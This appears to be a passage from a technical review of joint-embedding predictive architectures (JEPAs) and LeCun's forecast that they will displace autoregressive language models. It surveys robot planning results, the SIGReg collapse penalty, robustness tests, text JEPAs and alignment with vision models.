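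If diffusion models took over by March 2028, the New York forecast would be literally true, because LeCun said "autoregressive". The Seoul forecast that JEPAs would be mainstream by October 2030 would be no closer. Nor would he have been right about much of the reason. In his debate with Brown, he mainly objected to the autoregressive prediction of discrete tokens, The Decoder reported, and diffusion models still predict discrete tokens. (Some versions add their noise to the tokens' embeddings, which sounds more like a JEPA. But they still have to turn the result back into exact words, while a JEPA is free to discard detail.)

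### The Rush–Frankle wager

A public bet between Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cornell Tech and Hugging Face, is about whether transformers will keep their lead, not whether leading models will stay autoregressive. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027, when the bet ends, according to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*. Rush took the other side because of S4, a state space model, which reads a sequence by updating a running summary instead of comparing every token with every other.

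Rush already expected to lose in October 2022. He told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that teams training very large models avoid risky changes because they have to plan years ahead. He also described an argument that chip makers would design hardware around transformers, making rival architectures even harder to try.

With less than four weeks left, Rush looks almost certain to lose the bet, as he expected. When Fichtl and colleagues checked a popular chatbot ranking in July 2025, they found no model in the top ten that they knew to have an alternative architecture. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a similar question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art...* (2024), stood at 98% in October 2025, with 19 forecasters. In April 2026, Manifold's play-money traders gave Frankle only a 64% chance of winning, which may reflect doubt about the bet's wording as much as about the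 technology. Some models are hybrids, such as MiniMax-01, which uses full attention in only one of every eight layers, and the proposition doesn't specify how much attention makes a model "transformer-like". In 2022, Rush wasn't sure whether a diffusion model built from transformer blocks would count.

Neither result of the bet would be much evidence for or against LeCun's forecast. Mamba, a later state space model, has no attention but still writes token by token. If it had replaced the transformer, Rush would have won the bet, but the leading systems would still be autoregressive language models. Frankle could win even if JEPAs had replaced those models, since JEPAs can be transformers too. According to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Sam Altman of OpenAI has bet that someone will find an architecture as far ahead of the transformer as the transformer was ahead of its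 predecessors. That architecture could still work by predicting the next token, only better.

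## What can joint-embedding models do with images, video and robots?

Joint-embedding models are good at recognising actions in video, and robot arms have used them to plan short tasks such as picking up a cup. Planning improved a lot in 2026. On one real arm, a new way of scoring plans raised the number of successful trials from 60 to 85 out of 100. But the plans usually reach only a few seconds ahead, and in one simulated task, changing the background colour makes some planners fail almost every time.

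| Model | Date | Training data | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 2023 | Images | Predicts the embeddings of missing parts of an image |
| V-JEPA | 2024 | Video | Does the same for missing parts of a video |
| V-JEPA 2 | June 2025 | Over a million hours of video, then under 62 hours of robot data | Scale, and a second stage that predicts the effects of a robot's actions |
| LeJEPA | November 2025 | Images | SIGReg, a single penalty that prevents collapse |
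| LeWorldModel | March 2026 | Recordings of simulated tasks | Trains a small encoder and an action predictor together |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | March 2026 | Video | More detailed embeddings of each part of a frame |

### Recognising actions in video

According to the survey *World Models* (2026), I-JEPA needed much less computation than its main rivals, which were contrastive methods and masked autoencoders (models that reconstruct missing pixels).

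V-JEPA's developers tested it by freezing the encoder and using its embeddings to classify videos. It scored about six points higher than the methods they compared it with on Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects. Identifying the action in these clips often requires seeing motion, since a single frame can't show whether someone is opening or closing a box. On Kinetics-400, where a scene's appearance is often enough to identify the activity, V-JEPA was only competitive.

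Assran and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2 identified the right action in 77.3% of the Something-Something clips. Another test, Epic-Kitchens-100, measures how well a model predicts what a person in a kitchen video will do next. According to *World Models*, V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7% on this test, where a prediction counts as right if the correct action is among the model's five best guesses. These results are good evidence that the embeddings keep information about motion, but the tests don't measure whether a model can choose actions.

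Assran and colleagues also used the V-JEPA 2 encoder to train a language model that answers questions about videos. The JEPA supplies the visual input and the language model remains the central component, which is the opposite of what LeCun forecast.

Mur-Labadia and colleagues designed V-JEPA 2.1 to produce "dense features", embeddings that describe each part of a frame in detail. V-JEPA 2 may have been weak at this. In *AD-E2E-JEPA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier comparison of encoders for planning in which the image encoder DINOv3 did better than V-JEPA 2. They suggest that DINOv3's denser embeddings could be the reason.

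### The V-JEPA 2 robot experiment

V-JEPA 2's robot data came from DROID, a public collection of robot arm recordings. After training the action predictor on it, the researchers ran the planner on Franka arms in environments new to the model. The tasks were reaching, grasping, and picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, according to Meta's *INTRODUCING V-JEPA 2*.

The planner that predicted embeddings took about 16 seconds to choose each action, compared with about four minutes for one that generated pixels. But 16 seconds is still very slow for a robot. A task of 30 actions would take about eight minutes, mostly spent computing.

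The robot also depended on people for its goal photographs, including the intermediate ones that longer tasks needed.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, later tested the same recipe on a different arm. They trained a predictor on 29,500 DROID episodes, using the frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, and then fine-tuned it on 200 recordings from their own arm. With a photograph as the goal, it succeeded in 60 of 100 trials:

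- 14 of 20 at reaching
- 12 of 20 at pushing
- 11 of 20 at moving a drawer
- 9 of 20 at pressing a button
- 14 of 20 at picking something up

The fine-tuning should have made this easier than working with an unfamiliar arm. But the recipe was the baseline for Hu and colleagues' own method, so they had less reason to optimize it. A robot that fails to reach its target in six of 20 trials is far from useful in a home.

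### How SIGReg prevents collapse

LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in November 2025, trains an encoder to give similar embeddings to two views of the same thing, such as two altered copies of a photograph. It has no predictor, so SIGReg has to prevent collapse on its own.

To prevent collapse, the training method penalises a batch of embeddings for departing from a standard Gaussian, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. If the encoder gives every photograph the same embedding, the variance is 0 and the penalty applies. The penalty also applies to a partial collapse, where the embeddings vary in some directions but not in others.

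SIGReg checks this on random projections, which turn each embedding into a single number x. As Zhu and colleagues explain, a theorem of Cramér and Wold guarantees that if these numbers followed the right bell curve in every possible direction, the embeddings as a whole would follow the full Gaussian. Checking a limited number of directions gives an approximation. For each direction, SIGReg runs the Epps–Pulley test, which is, up to a constant factor:

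T = ∫ | (1/B) Σ exp(itx_b) − exp(−t²/2) |² w(t) dt

B is the number of embeddings in the batch, and x_b is the projection of embedding b. At each frequency t, the test compares the batch's average of exp(itx) with the average expected from a standard bell curve, exp(−t²/2), and w(t) sets how much that frequency counts. The expected average is about 0.61 at t = 1. If every x is the same, the batch's average has size 1 at every frequency. The difference at t = 1 is then at least 0.39, so the penalty cannot reach zero.

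Earlier JEPAs relied on stop-gradients, moving-average encoders, losses with several terms, and pretrained encoders, which French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* calls "a bag of tricks." LeWorldModel uses none of them and is small enough to train on a single GPU in a few hours.

SIGReg made JEPAs simpler to train, but researchers still use the older tricks for preventing collapse. Zhu and colleagues' driving model combines SIGReg with a stop-gradient and a frozen pretrained encoder. *MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) combines SIGReg with a moving-average encoder. Hu and colleagues found that a moving-average encoder wasn't enough when they trained their encoder together with the predictor. Without an extra penalty on low variance, the encoder collapsed, and success on a block-pushing task was 14% instead of 92%.

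### When do embeddings match the real world?

Preventing collapse ensures only that different inputs get different embeddings. For a planner, states that are close to the goal in reality should also be close to it in the embedding. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in a late-May preprint, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, that LeJEPA achieves this in a certain kind of world.

In that world, the state z is a list of numbers, such as the angles of a robot's joints. The numbers are independent of one another, and each follows a bell curve. Between one view and the next, the state changes according to

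z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is random Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar the two states are. The encoder sees only images, which may depend on z in a very complicated way.

The proof splits each entry of the embedding into a part that is linear in z, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃, … of its variance. The correlation between that entry in the first view and in the second is then

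w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

If ρ is 0.9, a purely linear entry has a correlation of 0.9 between the two views, while an entry that is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855. Training rewards similar embeddings for the two views, so it favors the linear entry. SIGReg also requires the entries to be uncorrelated and to have equal variance. Only rotations and reflections of z meet all these requirements. They leave distances unchanged, so the plan that looks best in the embedding is the best one, provided that the cost depends only on distances. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, apart from some standard background results that they took as axioms.

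They also proved that, among the worlds they considered, only the Gaussian has this guarantee. That makes the theorem much less reassuring about real robots, because the position of a door that is usually either open or shut doesn't follow a bell curve, and a cup and its saucer don't move independently. Another theorem in the preprint shows that imperfect training causes only limited errors, but it also assumes a Gaussian world.

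The preprint's robot experiment shows how much the assumption matters. When images showed a simulated two-jointed arm in poses drawn at random from a bell curve, a linear function of the joint angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the embeddings. When a trained policy controlled the arm, it explained no more than 50%. An arm doing a job keeps returning to the same few poses, so the most natural source of robot data fits the theory poorly. Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting data by something closer to a random walk, which is easy in simulation but could be slow and cause damage in a real kitchen.

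The theory also gives limited support for choosing SIGReg over the older VICReg penalty, because its main proof needs only uncorrelated entries of equal variance, which both penalties encourage. In tests on artificial data with up to 2,048 dimensions, both recovered more than 99.9% of the variation in the true state. SIGReg coped better when extreme values were more common than in a bell curve.

### Small changes break the planners

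In the other late-May preprint, *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested how robust these planners are. They built a shared testing platform, partly because at least five recent papers had each used their own version of the same search procedure. LeCun is a co-author of this preprint too, so the results don't come from an opponent of his approach.

Two of the planners Maes and colleagues tested, LeWorldModel and the older PLDM, learn their own encoders. A third, DINO-WM, uses a frozen encoder pretrained on photographs and learns only to predict how its embeddings change. The team also tested goal-conditioned behavioural cloning, which copies an expert's actions without using a world model.

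In Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time, DINO-WM 92%, PLDM 78% and cloning 75%. On a task with a cube, DINO-WM succeeded 86% of the time, cloning 84%, LeWorldModel 72% and PLDM 62%. All three world models therefore beat cloning on the first task, but on the second, cloning beat LeWorldModel and PLDM, the two that had learned their own encoders.

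The researchers then changed the appearance of Push-T without any further training. Even with the original appearance, this version of the test was harder, and LeWorldModel succeeded only 50.8% of the time. The table gives success rates in percent.

| What changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Block colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
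| Pusher colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Block size | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Pusher size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Block shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Pusher shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |

The result for background colour is awkward for LeCun, because his main argument for JEPAs is that they can ignore irrelevant details. A plausible explanation is that the background never changed during training. Training encourages a JEPA to drop details it can't predict, such as ripples on a pond, but a constant background is perfectly predictable, so the encoder doesn't learn what to do with a different one. If so, more varied training data should help a lot. DINO-WM's encoder was trained on far more varied images, and changing the colour lowered its success rate less, but that rate was already so low that this is only weak evidence.

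Maes and colleagues also found that a model's prediction error was a weak predictor of whether its plan would work. Errors grew as the scenes became less familiar, but successful and failed plans had similar errors. Developers therefore can't assume that a model with a lower prediction error will plan better.

### A better way to score plans

Part of the problem is that planners usually score a plan by the distance between the predicted embedding and the goal's. Suppose a position is a single number and the goal is at 1. Plan A ends at 1 half the time and at −3 the other half. Plan B always ends at −0.5. A predictor that gives one answer will predict the average outcome of plan A, which is −1. Plan B looks closer, so the planner chooses it, even though it never reaches the goal.

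Hu and colleagues' model, S-JEPA (November 2026), scores plans differently. Its predictor learns to remove noise from the embedding of a future frame, given the present frames and a proposed series of actions a. To score the actions, the planner adds noise to the goal's embedding g and measures how well the predictor can restore it:

cost(a) = Σ λ_τ × average of ‖ f(g_τ, τ, a) − g ‖²

Here g_τ is the goal with noise of level τ, f is the predictor and λ_τ is the weight of each noise level. The average is over random draws of the noise. If the actions could plausibly lead to the goal, the predictor can restore the goal well from its noisy version, and the cost is low. In the example, a slightly noisy 1 is a recognisable outcome of plan A, but under plan B the predictor would pull it towards −0.5. When the noise leaves nothing of the goal, the predictor can only output the average outcome, and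 the cost becomes the usual distance.

To test this, Hu and colleagues simulated a wall with two gaps, one of them blocked, and the planner couldn't see which. S-JEPA reached the goal beyond the wall in 86% of trials, compared with 42% for the same predictor using the usual distance and 38% for DINO-WM. The advantage disappeared when the same gap was always open. This is strong evidence that a planner sometimes needs to represent several possible futures. LeCun's 2022 proposal included this ability, but V-JEPA 2 did not.

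S-JEPA also did better on CALVIN, a set of simulated table-top tasks for a robot arm. The comparison covered 1,011 tasks and used the frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder throughout.

| Goal | Cost | Trained to look ahead | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Distance | 0.5 seconds | 27% |
| Picture | S-JEPA's | 0.5 seconds | 46% |
| Picture | Distance | 2 seconds | 31% |
| Picture | S-JEPA's | 2 seconds | 57% |
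| Written instruction | S-JEPA's | 0.5 seconds | 52% |
| Written instruction | S-JEPA's | 2 seconds | 63% |

S-JEPA can take a written instruction because its predictor also learns to turn a sentence into a suitable goal embedding. This removes one of the V-JEPA 2 robot's most inconvenient limits, but it requires some training data with written labels. On the real arm, S-JEPA succeeded in 85 of 100 trials with a picture and 94 with a typed instruction. Pictures may have done worse because they specify details that the arm can't achieve in the time available.

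Grasping was much harder. In the simulation, the version that looked half a second ahead succeeded on 69% of the tasks that didn't need a grasp, but only 28% of those that did. With one fixed camera and no camera on the gripper, the success rate on grasping tasks fell to 3%.

The new cost function is also faster to compute. The predictor directly predicts the end of a candidate plan, so the planner doesn't have to work through every step. Fifty trials of Push-T took 50 minutes, compared with 7.7 hours for DINO-WM's planner, and the success rates were almost equal (90% and 92%). The method also worked on a released navigation model without further training, cutting planning time per route from 188 seconds to 4.5 with about the same error. On the real arm, each round of planning took 1.2 seconds.

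### Longer tasks

S-JEPA's cost function is useful only about as far ahead as its predictor was trained to predict. Hu and colleagues tested this by ranking an action from a successful demonstration against a grid of alternatives. A predictor trained half a second ahead ranked the demonstrated action in the best 0.4% when the goal was half a second away, but did no better than chance when the goal was two seconds away. A predictor trained two seconds ahead ranked it in the best 2% at the longer distance. The experiment did not test longer horizons.

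A robot can finish tasks that last longer than its planning horizon by replanning frequently, but it often fails partway through a series of tasks. In CALVIN's official test, which gives five instructions in a row, the S-JEPA with a half-second horizon completed an average of 1.43 instructions before failing. It succeeded on the first instruction 60% of the time.

*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a model that learns to suggest actions as well as predict their results, so the planner can choose among sensible candidates instead of random ones. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, while planning 32 times faster. The model can also act on its suggestions without planning, much like the reflexes in LeCun's 2022 design, although LeCun expected reflexes to learn from the planner.

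LeCun's preferred solution for long tasks was a hierarchy whose upper levels plan in large steps. One such planner, built by Matoses Gimenez and colleagues, plans at the level of skills. It succeeded on over 90% of simulated block-stacking tasks that needed up to six skills, and did worse on longer ones, which needed up to 14. But it read the positions of the blocks directly, and researchers had hand-written the rules for when each skill was possible.

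A version that learned its own description of the skills matched the hand-written version on tasks with one skill. On tasks with two to five skills, its success rate was only half to three quarters as high, largely because it lacked information about which actions were possible in a given situation. Even this version didn't have to learn where one skill ends and the next begins, because its demonstrations were already divided into complete skills.

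Beyond six skills, the limit was the search and not the world model's predictions. This matters for LeCun's programme, because a better JEPA alone wouldn't fix it. (HWM, another system that Matoses Gimenez and colleagues describe, is closer to his idea. It learns world models at several timescales, and its upper level predicts subgoals for the lower one.)

### Driving and StarCraft

Driving is a harder test of speed than moving blocks. Zhu and colleagues, including LeCun, found that existing JEPA planners were either accurate but took over a minute per scene, or fast but poor at planning, as LeWorldModel was. Their own model compresses the output of a frozen DINOv3 encoder to one-sixteenth as many patches, with embeddings a quarter as long. It can compare 256 possible paths in 0.8 seconds, about 100 times faster than the accurate planners.

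The goal was the picture the car's camera recorded at the end of the human driver's route, on average 20 metres away. The planner chose a path that ended 4.0 metres from the driver's final position when it had 256 options, and 2.8 metres away when it had 8,192. A car in real use would not have this picture in advance, so this tests the world model and not a complete driving system.

With 8,192 paths, the planner scored 86.5 for driving quality on the NAVSIMv2 benchmark, but 72.9 once the benchmark's safety terms were included. The drop is expected because the planner ranks paths only by how closely the predicted view matches the goal, with no penalty for danger. An ordinary system that imitates human drivers scored 85.4 with the safety terms included when the researchers gave it the same compressed embeddings. On this benchmark, the JEPA was more useful for imitation than for planning.

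Kaplowitz and colleagues used a JEPA to train teams of units in the video game StarCraft. The units practised in games simulated by the world model, so they could act without searching in the real game. On four of eight tasks, the system matched or beat the average win rate of the best comparable world model. It beat the best method without a world model on seven. This extends JEPAs to situations where the result depends on several agents, but all the tasks come from one game.

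### How close is this to the 2022 proposal?

Perception has progressed the most of any part of LeCun's 2022 design. The V-JEPA 2 encoder worked in both simulation and the real world without changes to its weights. Early signs suggest that what a predictor learns can also transfer. When Hu and colleagues applied a predictor trained only in simulation to video of their real robot arm, the predictor's cost fell as the arm got closer to finishing the task.

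The effect of more data on planning is much less clear. Quadrupling the CALVIN data raised S-JEPA's success rate only from 46% to 49%, while training it to look further ahead added 11 points. But the model wasn't trained for more steps on the larger dataset, so this was a weak test of scale. LeWorldModel, with 15 million parameters, is tiny compared with language models, and larger versions might be less brittle.

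The planners also needed separate predictors for a robot arm, a car and a StarCraft team, whereas LeCun wanted a single world model that a configurator could adapt to each task. Most lack the built-in drives and critic he proposed, and only measure progress towards a goal someone has set.

In the longest demonstration on Hu and colleagues' real arm, an operator typed four instructions one at a time, and the arm planned the movements for each and detected when it had finished. It completed 11 of 15 such sequences, a good result for a method this new. But the operator chose the steps and their order, whereas in LeCun's design the upper levels of the hierarchy would do this.

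## Can joint-embedding models replace language models on text?

Joint-embedding models have not replaced language models on text so far. In October 2026, Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun reported a small text JEPA that matches a vision model on which things are similar more closely than language models hundreds of times its size do. But it can't generate sentences, and researchers who want text from a joint-embedding system use a language model or train a separate text decoder. If that language model also determines the content of the text, it is still the central component, and LeCun's forecast has not come true.

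### Why text is hard for a JEPA

The main argument for JEPAs, that predicting every pixel wastes effort on irrelevant detail, is weaker for text. Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, notes that text is already compressed and made of discrete tokens.

*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) also describes a specific obstacle. As with the robot planners, a JEPA that makes a single guess predicts the average of the possible answers. If "hot" and "cold" are equally likely to complete "The soup was too ___", and their embeddings are +1 and −1, the best guess is 0, which matches neither word. Training can remove the remaining error by moving the two embeddings together until the model no longer distinguishes hot from cold. A language model avoids this by giving each word a probability of 0.5. The problem is smaller for images because the pixels around a missing patch usually leave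 fewer possibilities.

Dinh and Vo trained one JEPA on 100,000 English sentences with short spans missing, and another on 100,000 photographs. The image model trained normally, but the text model's embeddings collapsed, becoming more and more alike and of little use for other tasks. This happened in five runs on different sentences. The runs were short and used little data, and data2vec, a 2022 model that predicts embeddings, had already achieved competitive results on text, according to *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025). Collapse is therefore a risk on text, but not inevitable. Dinh and Vo think a text JEPA needs some way to keep several possible completions, which LeCun's 2022 design would have provided through its latent variable.

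### LLM-JEPA: an extra loss for a language model

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, avoided the problem by keeping next-token prediction and adding a joint-embedding term:

loss = next-token loss + λ × distance(Pred(Enc(text)), Enc(code))

JEPAwiki's *LLM-JEPA* describes a model that uses text and code as two "views" of the same thing and learns to predict the embedding of one from the embedding of the other. For example, the text can be a GitHub issue that describes a problem, and the code can be the change that fixes it.

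This method improved on ordinary fine-tuning for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, according to *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*. The tests included school mathematics problems and turning plain English into database queries. But the improved model is still an autoregressive language model. The method also needs texts that come in natural pairs, such as an English description and the matching code, and most writing, including novels, has no such counterpart.

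Later work has tried to remove the need for paired data. According to *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026), the same three researchers introduced *Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026) for this purpose. *DLLM-JEPA* applies the idea to diffusion language models and makes its two views by adding different amounts of noise to one text. It raised the score on the mathematics problems by 1.8 percentage points. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) kept the pairs but added a memory that replays relevant earlier examples during training, and it beat LLM-JEPA on four datasets. These results are evidence that a joint-embedding loss can be a useful addition to a language model, but none of them tests whether the loss would work on its own.

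### VL-JEPA: predicting the meaning of a text

*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) takes in images or video and predicts the embedding of a text, such as a caption, instead of its tokens. "A man slices bread" and "Someone is cutting a loaf" have almost no words in common, so a model trained on tokens has to learn each wording separately. If the two embeddings are close, a joint-embedding model can treat them as nearly the same answer.

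With the same vision encoder and training data, *VL-JEPA* did better than a standard token-predicting model while using half as many trainable parameters. This is good evidence for predicting embeddings when the task is to understand a video. A program can often use the predicted embedding directly, for instance to pick the closest of several labels. But when someone wants a sentence, a small text decoder has to turn the embedding into words. A caption is also much easier to decode than a legal argument, where the exact wording and the order of the steps matter.

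### Do vision and language models converge?

The most ambitious claims for text JEPAs come from research on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They had observed that as vision models and language models get larger, their embeddings become more similar, although one kind learns from pixels and the other from text. They suggested that both are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. (In Plato's allegory of the cave, prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and text would be two sets of shadows.)

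The usual measure of this similarity is the share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common. For example, a vision model could embed five photographs while a text model embeds their captions. For each item, we would list the two closest others in each model. One photograph might show a lion, with the caption "A lion watches a tour bus".

| Item | Closest photographs | Closest captions | In common |
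|---|---|---|---|
| Kitten | Puppy, lion | Puppy, lion | 2 |
| Puppy | Kitten, lion | Kitten, lion | 2 |
| Lion | Kitten, puppy | Kitten, bus | 1 |
| Bus | Van, puppy | Van, lion | 1 |
| Van | Bus, puppy | Bus, puppy | 2 |

The models share 8 of 10 neighbours, so their alignment score is 0.8. The standard test uses ten neighbours and 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, where the score expected by chance is about 0.01. The score depends only on which items are close to each other, so it can compare embeddings of different lengths.

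### The theorem

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun proved a version of the hypothesis. The proof assumes a world with a finite number of possible scenes, in which every photograph or caption identifies its scene exactly. One JEPA trains on pairs of photographs and another on pairs of captions. As in LeJEPA, training brings paired embeddings together, and a penalty prevents collapse.

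If the photograph pairs and the caption pairs link the same scenes equally often, the two models face the same mathematical problem. Each must assign a list of numbers to every scene so that linked scenes are close and the whole set is spread out. Whether a scene arrives as pixels or as words makes no difference to the best solution. If that solution is unique apart from rotations, then for every scene z

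Enc_image(photograph of z) = Q × Enc_text(caption of z)

where Q is a single rotation, possibly with a reflection. Rotations don't change distances, so the two models would have identical neighbours and an alignment of 1.

Real models score around 0.2, which suggests that the theorem's assumptions are far from reality. A caption such as "a dog on a beach", for example, fits millions of different scenes. The theorem also assumes perfect training on unlimited data. PyTorchKR's *플라토닉 표현 정리* (2026) points out that uniqueness was proved only for a simpler penalty than SIGReg, which the experiments used. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets all the conditions. The theorem covers only JEPAs that compare two embeddings directly, not those with a learned predictor, which LeCun needs for planning.

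A second result lets the two models' training pairs differ and limits how far apart their embeddings can then be. This is more useful in practice because it implies that better-matched pairs should bring the embeddings of real models closer together.

### Next-token prediction as a JEPA with poor pairs

The October paper also explains why its authors regard next-token prediction as a poor JEPA. If h(c) is the embedding of the context c, and each token v in the vocabulary has its own vector w_v, the loss for the actual next token y is

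−log P(y | c) = −h(c) · w_y + log Σ exp(h(c) · w_v)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The first term pulls the context's embedding towards the vector of the right token, like the prediction term in a JEPA. The second penalises a context that matches every token at once, so it does the work of an anti-collapse penalty.

One argument for training on pairs of captions that two people wrote for the same photograph, rather than on the beginning of a document and its continuation, is that the captions share little except the scene. The two parts of a document have the same author, so they share vocabulary and style as well as subject matter. A model trained on them will use part of its embedding to record writing style, which no photograph contains.

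Balestriero and LeCun tested this step, which they call "heuristic", by training three encoders on the same captions and measuring how much each one's embeddings depended on the scene, on a scale from 0 to 1. A JEPA trained on different captions of the same photograph scored 0.80, a JEPA trained on fragments of a single caption scored 0.66, and a next-token model scored 0.61. Showing the next-token model two captions of the same photograph together barely improved its score, so the JEPA's advantage came from how it used the pairs and not just from the extra information.

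Style is a distraction when the goal is to match pictures, but a model that writes needs to keep the wording. In a program, the exact characters are essential, since confusing "less than" with "less than or equal to" can cause a bug. Having to predict the exact wording makes next-token prediction inefficient for matching photographs, but it may also be much of the reason the method is good at writing.

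### Smaller than its rivals, and better aligned

For the main experiment, Balestriero and LeCun trained a 109-million-parameter text JEPA on the texts accompanying 940 million web images. The table gives each model's alignment with DINOv2, a widely used vision model.

| Text model | Parameters | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Text JEPA | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
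| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 0.140 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 0.128 |
| Next-token model, same texts and size as the JEPA | 109 million | 0.111 |

The JEPA shares about 1.8 of every ten neighbours with DINOv2, and the best language model shares about 1.5. The gap is modest, but the JEPA was trained on less than a hundredth as much text, and it also scored higher on a second measure and on a second set of images.

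The claim of 42 times fewer samples comes from comparing the JEPA with the next-token model in the last row. The JEPA reached 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, and the next-token model reached 0.111 after 900 million. Each JEPA sample contains three texts, so the JEPA used 14 times fewer texts. Even that figure may be too high, because the next-token model was scored only at the end of training and could have reached that level earlier. The researchers also tuned settings only for the JEPA. A comparison of smaller models with the same number of samples is more reliable, and the JEPA still led, 0.108 to 0.071.

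A bigger problem with the comparison with Qwen and Llama is that two of the three texts for each image came from LLaVA, a language model that describes pictures. The JEPA never saw an image, but it learned from descriptions by a model that had. A smaller experiment used only each image's original web caption and a paraphrase by a language model that couldn't see the picture. Alignment fell from 0.107 to 0.060, hardly better than the 0.055 of a JEPA trained on fragments of the original captions. So most of the gain depended on having good descriptions of the images.

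The result was also sensitive to the weight on SIGReg. One run with twice the weight scored 0.121, below Mistral-7B. The researchers chose the lower weight for their other runs after seeing that score. The average of all four runs, 0.168, still beats every language model they tested.

### Writing, answering, proving and coding

None of these experiments tests whether a text JEPA can do what people use language models for. The model only turns a short text into an embedding, and the paper doesn't test it on writing essays, solving mathematics problems or fixing programs. The text encoders in the smaller experiments read at most 64 tokens at a time.

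The closest thing to a test of language ability measures how closely a model's similarity ratings for pairs of sentences match people's. One of the text JEPAs had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings, which is higher than the 0.35 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, but well below the 0.83 of a standard sentence encoder trained on a billion pairs of sentences.

Even among language models, a higher alignment score doesn't always mean greater ability. Mistral-7B scores higher on alignment than Qwen2.5-32B, which is over four times its size and from a later generation.

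Balestriero and LeCun got their system to caption photographs. A vision model embeds the photograph, and a rotation moves the embedding into the text JEPA's space, where a decoder turns it into a sentence. They first trained a small decoder from scratch, then switched to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model that they fine-tuned on captions. Both decoders write one token at a time. The rotation shows that the two spaces match, but the captions' fluency comes from next-token prediction.

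### Platonic Reasoning

In a follow-up in November, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) addressed part of the objection about image descriptions. For each of ten million Wikipedia sentences, they had a text-only language model write two descriptions of the same imaginary photograph. A text JEPA trained on these descriptions aligned with a larger version of DINOv2 more closely than any of the 30 language models they tested, which had up to 284 billion parameters. The JEPA's training used no images this time, but a language model still wrote the training pairs.

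Qwen2.5-72B, from 2024, scored highest of the 30 models. Newer models such as Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b scored lower, which is further evidence that alignment is a poor predictor of ability.

The follow-up's main contribution is a way to answer questions about data that language models can't easily read, such as physical simulations and brain recordings. For a question about a simulated fluid, it works like this:

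1. Walrus, a model trained on simulations, turns the simulation into an embedding.
2. A linear map, fitted on only ten simulations with written descriptions, converts this into an embedding in the text JEPA's space.
3. The program looks through a large collection of descriptions and picks the five with the closest embeddings.
4. It puts those descriptions and the question into a prompt for gpt-oss-120b, an ordinary language model with unchanged weights, which writes the answer.

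The answers scored 66.2 out of 100. Leading open models that can read images, fine-tuned on the same ten examples, scored at most 51.3. With five random descriptions in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b scored 36.4, so the search was clearly finding useful ones. (gpt-oss-120b was also one of the two judges, which may have helped it, although the other judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was among the competitors.)

The score rose to 69.0 when the researchers replaced the text JEPA with gte-base, an off-the-shelf sentence encoder. Walrus isn't a JEPA either, so the better version contained no JEPA. Balestriero and LeCun attribute this result to the collection, which had only 1,266 distinct descriptions, few enough for any good encoder to distinguish. They found that the text JEPA did help with questions about photographs. But on those questions, a decoder trained on text scored 44.1 with ten examples, while Qwen3.8-27B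 scored 42.8 from the question alone and 81.5 when also given the picture.

In the simulation experiment, the language model does the reasoning, and the embeddings determine what it reads first. At Davos, LeCun had instead forecast that language models would no longer be the central component.

### Press claims of vindication

News coverage of the October paper went well beyond these results. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...*, reported the claim that a small model well supplied with data models the world better than a language model 660 times larger. The article quotes an AI influencer who wrote on X, "Yann LeCun avait raison" ("Yann LeCun was right").

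He was right about a narrower point, that a JEPA trained on well-chosen pairs needs much less text than next-token prediction to match a vision model's measure of similarity. This supports his view that next-token prediction is a wasteful way to learn about the visible world. But calling the result "a better picture of the world" assumes that DINOv2's picture is correct, and DINOv2 misses some things. For example, its training makes it less sensitive to colour, so a text model can ignore colours and still score nearly as well. The headline's suggestion that size doesn't determine a language model's quality would need a test of quality, such as answering questions.

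Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, makes a separate claim that is easy to confuse with this one. He relies on research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that different language models learn such similar embeddings that rotating and rescaling one model's can convert them into another's. They compared language models only with one another, so their finding is not evidence about whether a JEPA could replace a language model.

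## Which approach leads in modelling the physical world?

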